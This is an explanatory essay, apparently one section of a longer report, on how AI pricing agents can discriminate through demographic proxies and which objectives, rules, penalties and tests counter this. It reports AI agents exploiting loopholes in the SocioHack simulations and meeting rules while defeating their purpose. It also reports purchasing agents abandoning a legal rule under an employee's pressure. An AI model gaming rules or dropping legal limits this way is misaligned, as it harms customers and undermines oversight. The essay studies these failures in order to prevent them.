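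### Pricing by a demographic proxy

None of these experiments has shown a profit-driven language model setting prices by a demographic proxy. Liu and colleagues describe no test of prices by group, and the purchasing agents chose suppliers instead of setting prices. The vending machine agents did set prices, but Claude Fable 5.2 recalled that the simulation gives each product its own price sensitivity, reference price and baseline sales. If that is the whole model of demand, the simulation has no customer groups for an agent to tell apart.

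The personal agents that steered richer users toward more expensive options chose among fixed prices. They included the agents with sponsored airlines in Wu and colleagues' study.

The missing experiment could use a language model with the sales table from the two-ZIP-code example and an instruction to maximize revenue. The model could work out the same two prices. If the law allowed prices to vary by ZIP code, the model could charge the protected group more on average without finding a subtle loophole or evading any rule.

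## Ways to write and check the objective

A seller who gives the two-ZIP-code sales table to an AI agent has to decide what to ask for besides revenue. Anything the seller leaves out has no weight in the agent's choice.

### What happens to the things an objective omits

Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019), in *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, considered software that searches a large set of business strategies for the one with the highest return. Their example is an insurer whose software might exploit customers' reluctance to shop around. They call a strategy unethical if customers, regulators or others might later penalize the company for it, for example with a boycott or a fine. The software doesn't foresee the penalty, so

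apparent return = true return + expected penalty + estimation error.

If unethical strategies are as good as ethical ones after subtracting penalties, they look better before. Software that picks the highest apparent return will then choose them more often than chance would. Beale and colleagues measure the effect with an odds ratio,

Υ = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [η ÷ (1 − η)],

where η is the share of strategies that are unethical and p is the probability that the software picks one. If 5 percent are unethical, a random choice has odds of 1 to 19. With a ratio of 10, the odds become 10 to 19, a probability of about 35 percent.

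The ratio depends on how returns vary. If they follow a normal distribution, the best few of a million strategies earn almost the same, so even a slight advantage determines which one earns the most. As the number of strategies grows, the probability of an unethical choice approaches 100 percent. If a few strategies earn far more than the rest, luck matters more and the ratio levels off. In one such case, the ratio is about 1.4 if unethical returns vary 5 percent more than ethical ones, and about 17 if they vary 50 percent more.

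Beale and colleagues call their model "deliberately oversimplified". Their main results treat the strategies' returns as independent, although two similar price lists will earn similar amounts. Their definition also fits much discriminatory pricing poorly, because it counts a racial gap as ethical if nobody will ever discover or punish it, and the principle then doesn't apply. Still, they usefully advise people who can't inspect every strategy to start with those that have the highest apparent returns, because the software is most likely to choose one of them.

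In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) dropped the penalty and studied objectives that list only some of the things a person values. They assumed that resources are limited, so giving up some of one thing always makes room for more of another. They proved that if the software settles on a final state, everything the objective leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the software could improve its score by giving up a little more of something left out.

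One of their examples is a website scored on advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety of content and community well-being. No score can go below zero, and the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the software maximizes only the first two. It may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20, but it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14. A designer who stopped checking when the total was 20 would think the objective worked.

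They also gave conditions under which the loss has no limit. Some omitted value must be able to fall far enough, and any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable.

The two-ZIP-code seller doesn't fit the theorem exactly, because a wider racial gap doesn't always bring in more money. Revenue peaks when 75 percent of the group and 33 percent of everyone else get the high price. If the group lived mostly in B, the same objective would give its members the high price less often than everyone else. The theorem helps explain why a revenue objective doesn't protect equal treatment, but it can't predict which group will pay more.

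*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to extremely capable agents with fixed objectives that score outcomes instead of actions. Under the paper's conditions, nearly any such objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, because a safe one would require the designer to supply an impractical amount of information. An agent that acts at random does little harm, and one with suitably limited capabilities is useful.

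Their examples include a superintelligent agent running a power grid, but limiting an agent's options also helps when the stakes are a $20 price difference. With two prices and two ZIP codes, there are only four possible price lists, so the seller can check them all. Nobody could check every list if the agent set a separate price for each customer.

### Removing inputs

The seller could delete ZIP codes from the data. An inspector can verify this by reading the list of inputs, and nobody needs to know any customer's race. With no other data, the seller would charge everyone $100 and lose $600.

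The main objection is that other data can replace what the seller deletes. Suppose 80 of the 100 people in A own a certain phone, compared with 20 of the 100 in B, and that within each ZIP code owning the phone is unrelated to race or willingness to pay. If the software can use the phone data, it charges owners $120 and everyone else $100, because 76 of the 100 owners would buy at $120, just above the break-even point of 75. Now 65 percent of the group gets the $120 price, compared with 40 percent of other customers. Deleting ZIP codes has reduced the gap from 41.7 percentage points to 25, and the seller's gain from $600 to $120.

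If the phone were a slightly worse guide, with 70 owners in A and 30 in B, only 74 owners would buy at $120 and the seller would charge everyone $100. Deleting inputs can therefore work when the remaining data are poor, but companies with hundreds of variables rarely have such poor data. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) cites a study that found racial and gender bias in lending algorithms that didn't use race or gender. Deleting an input can also backfire. When researchers hid users' jobs from shopping agents, the price gap between richer and poorer users grew.

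### Equal prices for customers who cost the same

A rule can restrict a system's results instead of its inputs. Strack and Yang analyzed a rule under which each group must face the same distribution of prices among customers who cost the same to serve. Prices can still be personalized, but if 10 percent of these customers in one group are offered a price of $80, 10 percent of those in the other group must be too.

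They assume a monopolist that knows exactly what each customer would pay. They proved that its best plan is to match customers across the two groups and set one price for each pair. In this hypothetical example, each group has two customers, and serving them costs nothing:

| Customer's group and willingness to pay | Price with no rule | Price under the equal-price rule | Price under an equal-outcome rule |
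|---|---|---|---|
| First group, $20 | $20 | $100 (doesn't buy) | $20 |
| First group, $80 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Second group, $80 | $80 | $80 | $20 |
| Second group, $100 | $100 | $100 | $80 |
| Seller's revenue | $280 | $260 | $200 |

Under the equal-price rule, both groups get one price of $80 and one of $100. The seller complies by offering $100 to someone who would pay at most $20. It loses only a $20 sale and can then charge the richest customer in the other group $100.

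Strack and Yang found the same behavior in their general model. Customers willing to pay little drop out of the market, those willing to pay the most are charged their maximum, and some in the middle pay less than they otherwise would. In one example with equally large groups and no costs, the seller keeps at least 95 percent of the total gains from trade (the amount by which customers' willingness to pay exceeds the cost of serving them). A single price for everyone would give the seller less than 40 percent. Under their assumptions, the rule always leaves the seller more than half of the gains.

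The rule may not help the group lawmakers had in mind. Either group can gain more than the other. A group gains less as its share of customers grows, because the seller then fits prices more closely to that group.

A stricter rule would also require both groups to buy equally often and pay equal prices when they do. In the table, this stops the seller from making an offer that nobody will accept, but all the savings go to the second group. In the general model, the stricter rule makes the group with lower willingness to pay worse off on average than the equal-price rule does. If that group is poorer, the stricter rule hurts the people with the greater need for protection.

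Another objection is that the seller needs to know each customer's group to match them, and using group membership to set prices may itself be disparate treatment. The rule also depends on an agreed measure of cost, which The Princeton Review never published.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing*, studied a rule that ignores groups and caps the difference between the highest and lowest price. Suppose customers' willingness to pay is spread evenly from $0 to $100 and the product costs nothing to make. A seller that knows what everyone would pay can earn an average of $50 per customer. With a cap of $20, its most profitable prices run from $40 to $60, and it earns $34. Of the $16 the seller loses, $8 goes to customers and $8 is lost because people who would pay less than $40 no longer buy. Xu and colleagues proved that, for several common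 types of demand, the cap benefits customers but reduces the combined benefit to customers and the seller. The cap needs no data on race, but one racial group could still pay the top price more often.

### Penalizing the gap

A seller can subtract a penalty for the racial gap from the revenue that the software maximizes:

score = revenue − penalty per point × gap in percentage points.

The two-ZIP-code seller gains $600 from a gap of 41.7 points, or $14.40 a point, so a penalty below that doesn't change the prices. With a penalty of $10 a point, the separate prices score $18,600 − $417 = $18,183, still more than the $18,000 from a single price, so the software keeps them. With a penalty of $20 a point, they score $17,767, and the software charges everyone $100.

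The threshold rises with the number of customers. With ten times as many customers, the gap is still 41.7 points but the gain is $6,000, so the penalty has to exceed $144 a point. A penalty that worked in a trial may be too small once the company expands.

A fine works the same way once the seller multiplies it by the chance of getting caught. A $2,000 fine with a 20 percent chance of detection has an expected cost of $400, less than the $600 gain. The fine deters the seller only if that chance exceeds 30 percent. The seller can also reduce the expected fine by making the gap harder to detect, whereas a penalty inside the software applies every time.

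The penalty doesn't determine how the software closes the gap. In the version of the example where 72 people in B would buy at $120, the best single price is $120. Separate prices earn $360 more than a single price, so a penalty above $8.64 a point leads the software to close the gap by raising the price in B, and nobody pays less.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models*, applied a similar penalty only to the part of a gap that exceeds a permitted amount. A penalty of zero imposes no constraint, and an infinite penalty makes the permitted amount a hard limit. They defined this amount as a fraction of the revenue-maximizing gap. If a seller would otherwise charge two groups $120 and $100, a fraction of one half permits a difference of $10. They proved that the best strategy uses as much of the permitted difference as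 possible, so whoever sets a limit should expect the software to reach it.

Defining the limit this way has two drawbacks. It allows a bigger price difference to a seller who would have discriminated more. It also slows learning, because the seller has to learn the unconstrained prices before it knows its limit. Over T rounds of sales, the revenue lost while learning grows roughly as T^0.8, compared with T^0.5 for a limit fixed in dollars. This slower learning is a reason to prefer a fixed limit when an agent has to learn demand as it sells.

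### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A company may be able to reduce a disparity at no cost. Suppose two lending models each wrongly reject ten good applicants. Eight of the ten are Black under the first model, and five are under the second. The models are equally accurate, so a lender loses nothing by using the second. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains that such differences are common because many models can fit the same data equally well. Even retraining a model from a different random starting point can change which applicants it rejects.

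They showed that a model with a smaller disparity exists in most reasonable settings. Finding one is computationally intractable in general, but they argue that this is unlikely to stop a company in practice. Some of the alternative models they generated at random had smaller disparities on new data, sometimes with no loss of performance.

A company or plaintiff could also cheat with a model that memorizes the right answers for one set of applicants and approves everyone in another, which is possible if no two applicants are identical. The model would have perfect accuracy on the first set and no disparity on the second, but would be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts can't define a less discriminatory model by its scores alone, and that they also have to ask whether the model is reasonable, for example whether it is much more complicated than the original.

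*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) provides a rule for when a company can stop searching. This addresses skeptics' objection that the search could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. The company specifies the cost of training one more model and the value it places on reducing the disparity. If a model costs $1,000 to train and the company values each percentage point of reduction at $10,000, it can stop once the next model is likely to reduce the disparity by less than 0.1 points. The method calculates an upper limit on the expected reduction, which the company could show to a court.

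In tests on credit and housing data, training about 60 models was enough, because each one after that reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. This answers much of the skeptics' objection, but only for retraining with the same procedure. A different set of variables might help more. The company also decides how much a percentage-point reduction in disparity is worth, and if it sets that value low, it can stop training new models almost immediately. American regulators haven't settled how much a company should spend. The housing department said in 2020 that companies needn't accept materially greater costs, then said in 2023 that some extra cost doesn't rule out an alternative.

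The approach is less promising for prices than for predictions. Only one of the two-ZIP-code seller's four price lists earns $18,600, and it has the racial gap. The best list without a gap earns 3.2 percent less, so a search for an equally profitable list without one would fail, and someone has to decide whether the loss is acceptable.

### Following the purpose of the law

Each of these remedies gives the software a precise rule, which it may satisfy while defeating the rule's purpose, as with the $100 offer to someone who would pay $20. Adding rules one by one didn't stop the model in the SocioHack simulations from finding new loopholes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that developers could instead design AI systems to reason about law as lawyers do and to respect its purpose. A system might also adopt what legal philosophers call an "internal point of view", accepting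 the law as a standard for its own conduct instead of just trying to avoid punishment, so it wouldn't decide whether to comply by multiplying the fine by the chance of getting caught.

A stated purpose can cover tricks that nobody thought to ban, but the same paper acknowledges that AI systems' legal reasoning would have to improve first. Kolt (2026) adds in *Superintelligence and Law* that legislators didn't write existing law with highly capable AI agents in mind, and that such agents may come to help write and interpret the rules that govern them. But Kolt, who also worked on the earlier paper, argues that people can and should shape how the law develops, and presents this approach as a way to do so.

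For discriminatory pricing, a more immediate problem is that the law's purpose may be disputed or missing. An agent that looked for the purpose of the 2026 version of Regulation B could reasonably conclude that the regulator wanted to allow unintended racial gaps in lending. For tutoring, the agent would find hardly any American law on unintended gaps. A company that wants its agent to avoid such gaps has to say so itself.

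### Testing for proxies

Someone has to check the results of whatever rule a company adopts. One method carries out Prince and Schwarcz's test with two regressions. The first predicts an outcome from the suspected proxy and any legitimate factors, and the second adds the protected characteristic. If the proxy's coefficient (its estimated effect) shrinks in the second regression, the proxy was standing in for that characteristic.

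The method can distinguish the two explanations for the higher price in A.

| What the regression predicts | Effect of living in A | Effect after adding race |
|---|---|---|
| Buying at $120, if group members are readier to pay | +20 points | +8 points |
| Buying at $120, if A has no rival shop | +20 points | +20 points |
| The price the seller offers, in either version | +$20 | +$20 |

As the last row shows, an auditor who has only the seller's prices will find no shift, because the ZIP code completely determines the price. The auditor needs sales records to tell the explanations apart.

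Huang and Hooker applied the method to prices that ProPublica had collected from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The quotes covered 923 ZIP codes and were all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher. The suspected proxy was the state's figure for average claims in each area. They checked whether its coefficient changed when they added a variable for whether most residents were nonwhite.

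They also corrected an error in the usual test. An auditor has to know how precisely the data measure the shift, and

variance of the shift = variance of the first coefficient + variance of the second − 2 × their covariance.

The usual test leaves out the last term, as if the two regressions came from separate data. Both use the same prices, so their coefficients move together and the shift is much more precise than the usual test suggests. Including the term reduced the standard error by 92 percent on average. All 34 insurers' shifts were then statistically significant, whereas none were under the usual test. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 insurers whose coefficient shifted by more than 10 percent, a threshold they chose themselves.

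These results are better evidence about the test than about the insurers, because the risk figures were several years older than the prices and may not match the figures any insurer used. The insurers' prices probably also depended on local factors that the regressions left out.

A simpler test compares the groups' prices after adjusting for legitimate factors. All 34 insurers failed it, charging $34 to $158 a year more in mostly nonwhite ZIP codes than in other ZIP codes with similar risk. The result depends on which factors the auditor accepts as legitimate. The two-ZIP-code seller's average price is $8.33 higher for the group than for everyone else, but the difference is zero if the auditor accepts ZIP code as a legitimate factor.

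Huang and Hooker also put the burden of proof on the company, which passes their test only if the data show that the gap is within a set tolerance. If the sample is too small to tell, the result is "insufficient information", which doesn't count as a pass. In an ordinary test, a company passes unless the data show a gap, so a small sample helps it. They recommend testing the final price, since an insurer can start with a fair estimate of risk and then make the price unfair by adjusting for demand.

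### The data that testing needs

Nearly all these tests require knowing which group each customer belongs to, but privacy law often discourages companies from collecting this information. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, generally prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

Companies can estimate race from names and addresses, as Meta did for its housing ads, but errors in the estimates can distort the measured racial gap. They can also ask customers their race, but customers may have a reason to lie. *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (Liu and Sun, 2025) cites mortgage research that estimated racial gaps to be 11 to 14 percent larger when lenders identified borrowers' race than when borrowers reported it themselves.

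Liu and Sun propose that a seller first charge everyone with similar characteristics the same price, so that nobody gains by misreporting their group. During this period, the seller learns how each group responds to prices. It then sets a separate price for each group but keeps the difference below what it would cost a customer to pose as a member of the other group. This method prevents false answers, but its prices depend openly on group membership, which discrimination law may prohibit.

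A safer option is to keep the data away from whoever sets the prices. A separate team would hold customers' answers, test each proposed price list and report only whether it passes. This still leaves a privacy risk, since someone could steal or misuse the team's sensitive data.

### A brief for a pricing agent

The two-ZIP-code seller currently charges $100 everywhere. It could give its agent these instructions:

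> Choose a price of $100 or $120 for each ZIP code, and earn as much revenue as you can within these limits. Among customers who cost the same to serve, the average price offered to any racial group, after discounts, may not be more than $2 above the average for everyone else. No amount of revenue justifies exceeding this limit. Use the accounts department's cost figures, not your own estimates. Send each price list to the testing team, which holds the data on race, and wait for a pass. "Insufficient information" is not a pass. Do not meet the limit by raising a price, or by making offers you expect customers to refuse, unless a manager approves. The purpose is that no racial group should pay more because of who its members are or where they live. If a plan meets the limit but seems to defeat this purpose, stop and ask. Report every list that fails and the revenue it would have earned. These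 instructions expire in 90 days.

The agent first proposes $120 in A and $100 in B. The testing team rejects the list because the $8.33 difference in average offers exceeds the $2 limit. The agent keeps $100 everywhere and reports that the limit cost $600. A manager who sees that figure every quarter can decide whether the limit is worth the cost, which nobody could do if the agent had dropped the proposal without reporting it.

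The expiry date follows from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that regular updates to an incomplete objective can keep improving results, as long as the software wastes nothing, changes things slowly between updates, and always has an objective that covers what people currently care about most. The seller should also technically block the agent from publishing a price without a pass, because purchasing agents in an earlier experiment often stopped following a legal rule when an employee complained about delays.

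The instructions leave a large loophole for cost differences. If the accounts department says that serving A costs $20 more per customer, the seller can charge $120 there, and the group will pay more on average. The testing team would then have to check the invoices to verify the extra cost.
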